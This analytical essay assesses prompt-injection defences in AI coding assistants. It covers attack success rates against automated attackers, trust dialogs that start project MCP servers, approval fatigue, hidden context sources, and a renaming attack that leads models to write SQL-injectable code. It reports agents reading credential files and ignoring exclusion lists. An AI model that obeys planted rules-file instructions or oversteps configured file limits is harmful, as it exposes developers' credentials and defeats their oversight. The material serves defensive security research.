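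Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts. For coding alone, the rate after 15 attempts was 0.3%, and for tool use it was zero. The attack success rate for the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was 9.2% after 15 attempts, and the rates for most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Anthropic published this comparison, which isn't quite even. The other companies' models may or may not have had extra safeguards switched on. The results also leave out models that contestants had attacked directly, because those tend to do worse on attacks written for them. Still, these details can't easily explain a gap as wide as 1% to 24%.

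Models differ in how well they resist injected instructions, so a company like Cursor, which lets its users choose the model, needs a sandbox good enough for the least resistant model it offers.

A model's score on the benchmark can also change when the model hasn't. Claude Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% at release, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but it is 4.8% in the Fable 5.1 card. Between the two reports, the test gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Gray Swan changed how it ran the Claude models.

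### How they do against an attacker that learns

In early 2026, Claude appeared most resistant to prompt injection when coding. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February figures that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, at least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time.

Anthropic's newer coding figures come from tests using Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then runs it without further training against the latest models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. In 2026 Gray Swan also built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks.

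The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, how many of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. The probes are a separate check on what a tool returns before the model acts on it. All four models were set to reason before answering.

| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
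|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5 with probes looks nearly safe against the older attacker, but the stronger attacker succeeded against the same model and probes in every scenario.

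Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test that goes far beyond what a real criminal could do. It practised on the same scenarios used to score it, whereas real attackers usually don't know exactly what system they are attacking and may be noticed after many failed attempts. This point is reasonable for a company's private systems but weaker for open-source projects and popular coding assistants, because an attacker can install the same assistant, download the same project and practise in private before planting anything. The test is also lenient in one respect, since Shade trained on earlier models rather than the ones it was scored against.

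The coding figures don't include auto mode's review of the assistant's actions. Anthropic tested that review, combined with the probes, only in web browsing. No attack succeeded there against Fable 5.1 in 110 environments with ten attempts in each, but the attacks were written against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt.

Anthropic has released two more models since. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies a weakness outside those gains: the model became more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste in themselves. This could also affect rules files, which Claude Code delivers as a user message, if the model treats them like pasted text. Anthropic released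 Fable 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### When another model answers

The 57% for Fable 5.1 mostly measures an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for requests related to hacking, and when it finds one, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened with about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was among them. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

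That record is impressive, but the classifier may have helped by diverting the attacks that looked most dangerous and leaving ones that were easier to resist.

Opus 4.8 also shows how much the choice of test matters, because it stood in for Fable 5.1 in all three:

- On the fixed benchmark, one attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs it answered, a rate of 0.06%.
- Against the older version of Shade, the rate was 9.77%.
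- Against the stronger version, it was roughly 89%, if 57% of all attempts succeeded and they all fell within the 64% that Opus 4.8 answered.

The benchmark and Shade use different scenarios, so the first figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two. But a tool maker who had seen only the first figure would have thought she could leave out the sandbox.

A developer may choose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to prompt injection but get an answer from a much less resistant model because of a safety measure aimed at a different danger. Only the provider can correct this. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Until that improves, a resistance figure is useful only if it covers every model that might answer.

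### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 200 attempts:

- At 1%, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of at least one success.
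- At 0.1%, the attacker's chance is about 18%.
- At 0.01%, it is about 2%.

Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help you predict the next. Real attempts seldom are. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The actual rates were 33.6% and 63%.

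The formula's estimate is too high because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In the older Shade test, 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 with probes succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance, about 39 of the 40 scenarios would have had at least one success. Only 18 did, and all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 22.

Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than the formula implies, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on later attempts than on the first. The stronger version of Shade shows this on a larger scale. After longer training, it succeeded in the same scenarios where the older version had mostly failed. Detection reduces the attacker's chances because it can end the series after a few tries.

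One planted line can also reach many people. Suppose 10,000 developers clone a project whose rules file contains an instruction to leak credentials, and their assistants obey it 0.1% of the time. On average, ten developers lose their credentials, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if they all use the same model in the same tool, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together. Most planted lines might then affect nobody, while an occasional one affects thousands, and the developers can't tell in advance which kind they have.

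### Do several layers fail together?

The earlier figure of 2% for attacks that get past both the model and the tool's controls is based on the assumption that the two fail independently. Anthropic's results allow a rough check of that assumption for one pair of defences, the model and the probes.

Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the attack success rate for Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, stopping about four in five of the attacks that would have worked. They cut the rate for Sonnet 5 only from 19% to 16%, when the same proportional reduction would have brought it to about 4%. The attacks that could fool Sonnet 5 seem to have been largely ones the probes also missed.

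As a result, Sonnet 5 was far more resistant than Opus 5 without probes but only slightly more resistant when both had them. A tool maker who multiplied the separate failure rates would have expected the combination to be about four times safer than it was.

This is a good argument for adding a sandbox, which doesn't depend on reading text. A sandbox may have bugs, but there is little reason to expect it to fail against the same attacks as the model, unless the attacker targets both.

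### Can anyone solve it completely?

In a December 2025 post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted the same month that the problem may never be fully solved. Its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, also from that December, lists both model-level training against prompt injection and product-level sandboxing as protections, so OpenAI was not relying on the training alone.

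The Opus 5 results don't resolve the doubts raised by the NCSC and OpenAI. They suggest that several layers together can stop a large set of known attacks, which neither organization disputed. Anthropic had reported that no attack on its browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios, a result reflected in The Decoder's headline about Opus 5. The September card gives a more modest picture. Without the extra safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven of 110 browser environments, and with auto mode they succeeded in none.

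Later statements have not gone much further. Anthropic calls preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities and plans to make the stronger version of Shade, which succeeded in nearly every scenario, its main coding test. Liu and colleagues argue in their 2026 article that filtering will stay fragile until assistants can structurally separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

A complete solution probably matters less than these statements suggest. Phishing and burglary have no complete solution either, and people still use email and leave their houses. A model could remain fallible but fail so rarely that a sandbox would no longer be worth the trouble. Sonnet 5's results come fairly close to that against the older attacker but are far from it against the stronger one.

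### What result would be good enough?

A tool maker relying on the model alone would need a low attack success rate from a demanding test. The attacker should train against the model being scored and any older model that might answer in its place. The scenarios should be coding tasks in the tool maker's own product, since AIShellJack found very different rates for the same model in two editors. Someone other than the model provider should run the test. The report should count the scenarios breached as well as the attempts that succeeded, because a model's resistance in other scenarios doesn't protect a developer working in a vulnerable one.

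The acceptable success rate for attacks depends on what the attacker can gain. If a tool maker would accept a 1% chance that a persistent attacker succeeds at least once in 200 attempts, the success rate per attempt could be no higher than about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a tester would need about 60,000 attempts in a row without a success, assuming the attempts were independent.

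Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests without a failure, but by the same calculation its true failure rate could still be about 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. The true rate may well be much lower, but a test of this size can't show that.

The result would also have to hold up against new attackers. One good score from Shade would not be enough, given what happened to Opus 5 when Gray Swan trained a better version of Shade. If several generations of attackers, each trained on the current model, kept failing, tool makers would have reason to loosen their controls. No published figure for a coding assistant meets that standard yet.

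Until one does, relying on the model alone is sensible only where there is little to lose, such as on an empty virtual machine with no credentials.

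## Can users judge what they are asked to approve?

If a model follows a planted instruction and the tool has no sandbox, the user's approval may be the only protection left for her credentials. Several vendors also treat whatever follows that approval as her choice, which is fair only if she could tell what she was agreeing to and was paying attention.

### One key press

A project can come with a list of MCP servers to run on the developer's machine. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by Utevsky for the security company Adversa AI, showed that a project could also approve its own servers in advance. Four command-line assistants then started them as soon as the developer accepted the trust dialog. The servers ran outside any sandbox, with all of the developer's privileges, before the model had done anything.

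This isn't prompt injection, but the same click also lets in the project's other settings, so the case is a good test of what accepting a trust dialog means. The four dialogs gave developers very different amounts of information:

| Tool | Mentions MCP servers | Lists the servers | Answer already selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
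| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Claude Code's dialog asked, "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and said that Claude Code could "read, edit, and execute files here". An MCP server can also read files elsewhere on the machine. Before version 2.1, the dialog included a warning that a project's MCP configuration could run code, and developers could trust the folder with MCP turned off. Anthropic removed both the option and the warning, which may have made the dialog easier to read but left out the most important fact for developers deciding whether to trust a project.

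Gemini CLI's list is the most useful of the four, but whoever wrote the project chose the names on it. In the example from Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, the malicious program is called "linter", the ordinary word for a tool that checks code for mistakes. A developer would also need to see the command, which the MCP standard already requires tools to show when they install a server with one click.

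### Is acceptance the same as consent?

Anthropic reviewed Adversa's report and declined to treat the behaviour as a vulnerability. It regards the trust dialog as the security boundary, and accepting it as consent to the project's whole configuration. The company had earlier fixed a flaw that let servers start before the dialog appeared, because that crossed the boundary, but it did not consider starting them afterwards a breach.

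Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but he objects that users don't know what they are consenting to. He argues that a reasonable person would take "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside it, and would not expect her approval to start programs that can read her keys and other projects.

He also finds Claude Code's warnings inconsistent. If a project's settings try to turn off approval prompts, a red warning appears with "No, exit" already selected, but no such warning appeared for settings that start a stranger's program. Anthropic answered that the two kinds of setting affect different parts of the product, and that the red warning is an extra layer on one of them, so its absence from the other doesn't mean a boundary is missing.

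Utevsky has the stronger argument. Anthropic can reasonably pick one moment after which a project's settings count as trusted, since few developers would tolerate being asked about every setting. But if the company relies on users' consent to set that boundary, it must tell them what they are consenting to, and its older dialog shows that a warning was practical.

Some of this has changed since May. Anthropic now documents a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, with exceptions for some sessions. That would resolve most of Adversa's complaint if a project can no longer give the approval itself. According to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026), the August version of OpenAI's command-line assistant now selects "No" by default when it asks about an unfamiliar folder, and a developer who declines can continue without the project's settings, rules and MCP servers.

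Even an informed approval can go out of date. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, trusting a folder once also covers every later change to it, and that the vendors regard this as intended. A developer who carefully inspects a project in January and trusts its folder has therefore also approved any changes its maintainers accept by June.

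Claude Code doesn't show a trust dialog on a build server, which tests proposed changes automatically with nobody there to answer. Utevsky found that Anthropic's official add-on for GitHub enables a project's MCP servers automatically. A stranger's proposed change could then start a program with access to the server's credentials. By Anthropic's own account of the boundary, these jobs don't have one, and at most the person who set up the job accepted the risk for everyone else.

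Utevsky advises running the assistant only on changes that someone has already reviewed, and keeping production credentials off the machines where it runs. Employers can also block project servers centrally, but Alex Polyakov, Adversa's technology chief, told Help Net Security that he hasn't often seen companies do it.

### What happens after fifty prompts

Trust dialogs appear once per project, while approval prompts can appear hundreds of times a day. Some of the strongest evidence against relying on approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which used to rely on them. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) explains why the company was replacing most prompts with a classifier that checks each action.

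For a controlled study, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Human review would have added little to auto mode. People caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, while still interrupting users for approval.

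Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop could also have occurred because people who clicked quickly got through more prompts and so made up more of the later group. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer protecting her own cloud account might refuse more dangerous commands, but she would have to refuse several times as many before approval could count as a dependable defence.

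In real use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of approval prompts. Most commands are probably safe, so that rate alone is weak evidence that users can't judge the prompts. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they evidently do push back when they care about the question and can follow it. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts turned off.

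In its reply to Adversa, Anthropic treats a single key press as consent to everything a project contains. That fits poorly with these results and with the company's own worry that users click "reflexively". Users probably pay more attention to a dialog that appears once per project than to the hundredth prompt of the day. But Utevsky says developers dismiss such dialogs dozens of times a week, and nobody has published a comparable test of trust dialogs.

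### Does auto mode cause less harm in real use?

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the assistant took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. An action counted as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

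These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. If, hypothetically, the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would turn up in about six per 10,000 manual sessions and seven per 10,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking.

Anthropic doesn't describe random assignment to approval modes either. If people working on live systems tended to keep manual approval, their sessions would contain more serious harm even if manual approval were safer. "Hadn't explicitly asked for" also doesn't mean "hadn't authorised", since a user in manual mode may well have clicked to allow the action that did the damage.

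The figures also don't measure resistance to an attacker. An assistant can delete the wrong table by mistake, and the grading didn't separate attacks from mistakes. Anthropic commissioned a separate test of attacks from Trajectory Labs, in which none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with auto mode's protections off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. The test also had no human reviewers for comparison.

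Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he points to the 11% it missed and wants more independent evidence on prompt injection. He doubts that any version could stop a malicious package whose harmful step looks like ordinary test setup. A tired human reviewer would probably miss that step too.

### How habits change with experience

In an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder. Experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for beginners.

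Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and interrupting can work well when an assistant is slowly heading in the wrong direction. It is much less useful against password theft, because the attacker may have the password before the user has read the line on her screen. Anthropic also says, in text reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the rise may just be people changing a setting they never wanted.

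Developers give mixed accounts of how carefully they review permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate.

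Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% of them often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. This is a problem for vendors' advice to review the code, because a command that reads a password file may leave no trace in the code.

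Developers who knew about the danger weren't more cautious either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more prompts. The survey can't show cause, but it gives little support to the idea that more warnings about incidents would fix the problem.

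### Would better prompts help?

Approval prompts usually show a command and leave the user to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the tool to approve actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

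Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much more information helps. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an AI agent doing office work, half of them violating the user's original instructions. In one, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor, but had built the file from data the user had said not to share. The volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt:

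| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

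The volunteers clearly made fewer mistakes when the prompt gave them more information. It is uncertain whether the arrangement of that information also helped, because the adjusted difference between the last two prompts could be zero. The best prompt took about 17 seconds longer than the short one. At 100 prompts a day, that is 28 extra minutes, and people would surely start skimming. The volunteers also had good reason to stay alert, since they made only 12 decisions and half the requests were malicious, whereas a developer may go months without seeing a malicious request.

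Asking users to approve fewer actions isn't enough by itself to stop them from allowing ones they didn't request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. Those who had to decide on all 18 actions allowed 40.3% of the unrequested ones. When a model cleared the harmless actions and left people only ten to review, they allowed 46.1% of the unrequested ones.

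A third group in Yan's study set their own rules beforehand and chose "ask me" for 81% of them. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since most people didn't mind the assistant calling the airport to confirm a flight. The study involved no attacker, and developers may judge commands better than the public judges travel bookings. Still, developers describe roughly the same behavior in themselves, wanting to keep the decision and then mostly saying yes.

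### What developers advise each other to do

Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Impossible to hide secret*, looked at what developers recommend when something goes wrong. They collected Reddit discussions of AI editors and coding agents up to March 2026, used a language model to pick out likely posts, and checked its choices by hand. That left 446 posts about security or privacy, and 1,318 comments with practical advice. They sorted the advice into 13 practices:

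| Practice | Comments |
|---|---|
| Restrict the tool through its settings | 345 |
| Review the AI's code by hand | 239 |
| Use version control | 232 |
| Keep secrets and sensitive files away from the tool | 143 |
| Run code in a sandbox | 105 |
| Use a model on your own machine | 94 |
| Check your organisation's rules | 74 |
| Ask the vendor, or change version | 74 |
| Read the documentation | 65 |
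| Keep memory and context separate between projects | 56 |
| Turn off data collection | 38 |
| Monitor extensions and connected tools | 24 |
| Keep logs of what the tool does | 20 |

A comment could recommend several practices, so the counts add up to more than 1,318. They measure how often Reddit commenters recommend each practice, not how many developers follow it or whether it works. People who have had a bad experience are also more likely to post.

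The sample also provides little evidence about prompt injection, which appeared in only 2.7% of the 297 security posts, or about eight. Deleted files were far more common. Version control is excellent advice for recovering files that an assistant has deleted, but it doesn't help once an attacker has stolen a password.

The community's most popular suggestion also depends on the tool maker, because users who follow it may be relying on a restriction that the product doesn't enforce. In 16.5% of the security posts, users complained that a tool had ignored their instructions, permissions or lists of forbidden files. Akhond and colleagues reproduced one such complaint: GitHub Copilot read a secrets file and tried to change it, even though they had configured it to leave the file alone.

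### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies tests developers on their own projects, over a long period, against rare attacks. An experiment that did would show how far developers can be held responsible for what they approve.

Researchers could recruit several hundred working developers and randomly assign them to different versions of the same assistant. One group would see short, generic approval prompts. Another would see prompts that name the exact program, its source and what it could access. Half of each group would be prompted for every command, and the other half only when an action left the sandbox or touched a credential. A third group would have no prompts, only the sandbox and an automatic check.

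Over a few months, each developer would meet one or two harmless simulated attacks, some in the trust dialog of a newly cloned project and some in an ordinary approval prompt. The developers would have to agree to this beforehand, without knowing when the attacks would come. Having agreed might make them more alert in the first week, so it would be better to start the attacks later. The researchers would count the attacks each group stopped, the legitimate requests it refused and the time it lost. They should also ask people afterwards what they thought they had approved, because someone can refuse by luck or accept with full understanding.

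If each developer faced one attack, a study would need only about 200 developers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 25% in the share of attacks stopped. Comparing more groups or looking for smaller differences would take more developers.

If developers stopped nine in ten attacks when approval requests were clear and infrequent, vendors could fairly hold them responsible for what they approved, and a vendor that still used a vague dialog would have no excuse. If they approved most attacks even when the requests were as clear as possible, their approval should count for very little in deciding who was responsible, and the tool maker would have to make the product safe for users who approve everything.

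## What users should be told about the context window and what they should ask

An approval prompt shows a user the action an assistant proposes, but not the text that led to it. That text is in the context window, and the user typed very little of it. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a typical Claude Code session in which about 7,850 tokens load before the developer types anything. Her first request, to fix a login bug, adds 45 tokens.

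In real sessions, the conversation can take up an even smaller share of the context window. *Understanding Claude Code's Context Window* (2025) reproduces one developer's readout, in which instructions, tool descriptions and memory files used about 56,000 tokens and the conversation used eight tokens. Claude Code now loads only the names of MCP tools until it needs one, which reduces the starting load but doesn't make it easier for users to see.

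### What enters the window unasked

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, mapped the sources that 12 agents draw on, most of them coding tools. Their results and Anthropic's walkthrough give a list that would probably surprise many users:

- The tool maker's standing instructions, or system prompt. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, "You never see it."
- Rules files, both from the project and from the user's own settings. Gemini CLI also searched the project's subfolders for them.
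- Notes that the assistant saved in earlier sessions.
- The names and descriptions of connected tools and of skills, which are instruction files for particular jobs.
- Facts about the machine and the project. Claude Code adds recent commit messages, the notes programmers attach to their changes, and Gemini CLI and Cline add the names of files.
- The file open in the editor, and code that the tool retrieves from elsewhere in the project.
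- Web pages, search results and command output that the assistant collects as it works.

In a cloned project, strangers wrote the rules file, the file names, the commit messages and the code.

Li and colleagues planted a random marker in each suspected source and checked whether it reached the model. They confirmed 282 sources, 15 to 41 per agent. Configuration files accounted for 97, add-ons such as skills and MCP servers for 79, memory and rules files for 68, and information about the machine or session for 38.

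Nearly two thirds of the sources reached the model with the system label, which carries the most authority. A project's rules file arrived as a user message in Codex and Claude Code but as a system instruction in Cline and OpenCode, so a line planted in that file has more authority in some tools than in others. Developers have no easy way to know which kind of tool they are using. Li and colleagues examined versions from spring 2026, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have since released changes in response.

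To check all this text, a user would have to know that it had loaded and be able to read it before the assistant acted on it. Li and colleagues needed 40 hours of manual work to list the sources of just two tools, even with the agents' source code. Nobody can reasonably expect a developer to do that before asking an assistant to fix a test. A vendor that makes users responsible for text its own product loads out of sight is giving them a duty they can't carry out.

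She can still open a rules file that she knows about, but one that matters may be several folders deep.

### The XOXO study

Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *XOXO*, surveyed seven coding assistants: GitHub Copilot, Cody, Codeium, Continue, Cursor, Replit and Tabnine. The researchers intercepted the traffic between the assistants and their models. All seven assistants gathered code automatically, and Copilot and Cody also took code from other projects. None let users view, limit or log what it had gathered.

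The researchers then showed how an attacker could exploit this without writing any instructions. A contributor renames something in the shared code without changing how the program works, so a reviewer has no reason to object. But when a colleague's assistant picks up the renamed code as context, the new name can lead the model to write worse code. In one demonstration, renaming a single variable made Copilot write a database query vulnerable to SQL injection. GitHub has since fixed that case.

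Like prompt injection, this attack exploits a gap in the developer's knowledge, since she doesn't know which of her colleagues' code the assistant has read. It isn't prompt injection, though, because the renamed code contains no instruction for the model to follow. The attacker also needs permission to change the project.

Štorek and colleagues measured the effect with a program that tried one renaming after another until a model failed a task it had previously got right. Across eight models, the program succeeded on 83.67% of tasks when any bug counted, and on 52.26% when the code had to work normally but contain a security flaw. The average over all three sets of tasks was 73.20%.

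These figures give the chance that a persistent search finds some harmful renaming, which is much higher than the chance that any particular renaming works. The search needed between 20 and 501 queries on average to cause a bug, and thousands to cause a security flaw. The best-known models in the study, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date.

The kind of damage may matter more than the rates. One function that Claude wrote failed only when its input was a list with a single item. In the three security cases that Štorek and colleagues examined closely, the model had left out a protective check, so a reviewer would have had to notice that the check was missing.

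Štorek and colleagues retrained models on examples of the attack, but it still succeeded more than 87% of the time. They tried this only on small, older models for analysing code, so the result is weak evidence about what a large provider could achieve by retraining.

They consider provenance tracking more promising. A tool would log the source of everything it gave the model, so that investigators could trace faulty code back to whatever had influenced it. But they expect the storage and computing costs to be prohibitive, especially if the logs have to cover many versions of a model. Investigators also couldn't repeat the request if the provider had withdrawn the model that wrote the faulty code. They suggest adapting methods from intrusion detection, where security teams already trace attacks through records of a computer's activity.

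### What current tools show

The survey's main finding no longer holds for Copilot. Microsoft's *Debug chat interactions* describes a view in VS Code that shows the system prompt, the user's prompt, the attached files and the tool results for each request. Some responses also list references. A developer who suspects a rules file has misled Copilot can check what the model received.

VS Code can also log the agent's activity, but the user has to turn the log on first, and it can't recover earlier sessions. Most people will think of it only after something has gone wrong.

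Claude Code shows less of the text but is quicker to check. Its `/context` command shows the size of each category and, according to Anthropic, lists the rules files and memory files that loaded. The `/memory` command opens them. A developer could run both before her first request and find the planted line, unless it used hidden characters.

During a session, the developer sees little of what Claude Code reads. When it reads a file, the terminal shows the file's name but not its contents. In Anthropic's example, a subagent (a helper with its own context window) reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token summary, and the developer sees only a brief mention of that summary.

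When a long session fills the window, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, so the text that misled the assistant may be gone from the window by the time anyone looks for it.

Other vendors have added more detail. GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026) announced that its cloud agent's logs now include setup output and the work of subagents. Salesforce's *Debug Logging* describes a full trace of exactly what its coding agent sent to the model and received. OpenClaw's *Context* gives the definition a user needs, that context is everything the agent sends to the model for a run, and explains how to inspect it.

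System prompts are easiest to read in open-source tools such as Codex and Cline, where anyone can look at the code. Copilot users can read its system prompt in the debug view. Claude Code users have no official way to read its system prompt.

Users can also keep some files out of the window. OWASP recommends listing files that hold secrets in the tool's own exclusion file, and warns that `.gitignore`, which tells version control to skip certain files, does not stop an assistant from reading them. Exclusion lists help protect passwords but do little against planted text, because the user would have to know which file contained it. They can also fail, as Akhond and colleagues found when Copilot read a secrets file they had told it not to read.

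### What coding agents send over the network

The most direct way to find out what a tool sends is to intercept it. Pye, in *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, did this with seven agents between July and September 2025. Each agent worked on the same small game, adding a leaderboard and saving the changes. Pye also asked each one to read a file of cloud credentials outside the project. Results for four of them show how much they differed:

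| Agent | What its requests contained | Response when asked to read the credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Junie | Earlier messages, the open file, the paths of recently viewed files and all changes from the session | Read them after confirmation |
| Gemini CLI | The whole conversation, tool results and the project's file structure | Refused |
| Codex CLI | Relatively little repeated text | Read them without asking |
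| Claude Code | The whole conversation and a long list of tools, usually 200 to 300 kilobytes per request | Usually read them after one confirmation |

These versions are more than a year old, so the table is a poor guide to how the products behave now. It does show that a request can include far more than the user's latest sentence.

Pye also found that the tools used models the user hadn't chosen. He had selected Claude Sonnet 4 in Junie, but Junie also sent the results of its actions to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for summarising. Claude Code used a smaller Claude model for several background jobs, including deciding whether a command needed the user's confirmation. A weaker model than the one the user chose may therefore process the same text.

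Tools also send data about their use. In one test run, Claude Code sent almost a thousand usage reports totaling 2.4 megabytes, though Pye could turn them off. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists five kinds of data flow besides the tool's requests to the model, each with its own control. The usage metrics never include code or prompts, but a feedback report contains a copy of the conversation, including code.

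OWASP recommends this kind of network inspection, but it is hard to do at home. Pye needed a lot of trial and error to decrypt most agents' traffic, and some components ignored the settings that should have sent their traffic through his equipment. An employer that watches traffic without decrypting it learns much less. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that agents install packages, run tests and open encrypted connections as developers do, and that a model on the developer's own machine produces no network traffic at all.

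Some companies send requests to models through a gateway, a server that forwards and logs them. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such a log with the agents' own records over 93 days. The gateway captured only 91 of 6,775 requests. The other 98.7% used subscription accounts, which bypassed it. This was one small group, so the share will differ elsewhere, but any company whose developers sign in with subscriptions could have the same gap.

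The agents' own records had errors too. In a separate test of 60 requests, Claude Code recorded the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the gateway had sent every request to a model from MiniMax, a Chinese company. An investigator with only Claude Code's record would have blamed the wrong model.

### A provenance record for the rules file

A provenance record, which notes the source of each piece of text as it enters the window, would make much of this investigation unnecessary. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) observes that an application can already tell whether text came from the system prompt, the user or an outside document. The tool can record this without determining whether the text is dangerous.

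For the developer who cloned a project with a planted line in its rules file, part of the record might look like this:

| Time | Text | Source | Author | Trust level | Shown to her first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | System prompt | The tool | Tool maker | Trusted | No |
| 09:14:02 | Rules file, except line 23 | Project cloned at 08:10 | The maintainers | Untrusted | No |
| 09:14:02 | Rules file, line 23 | Project cloned at 08:10 | An outside contributor | Untrusted | No |
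| 09:15:30 | Request to fix the failing tests | Keyboard | The developer | Trusted | Yes |
| 09:15:41 | Test results | A command the assistant ran | The project's code | Untrusted | Summary only |

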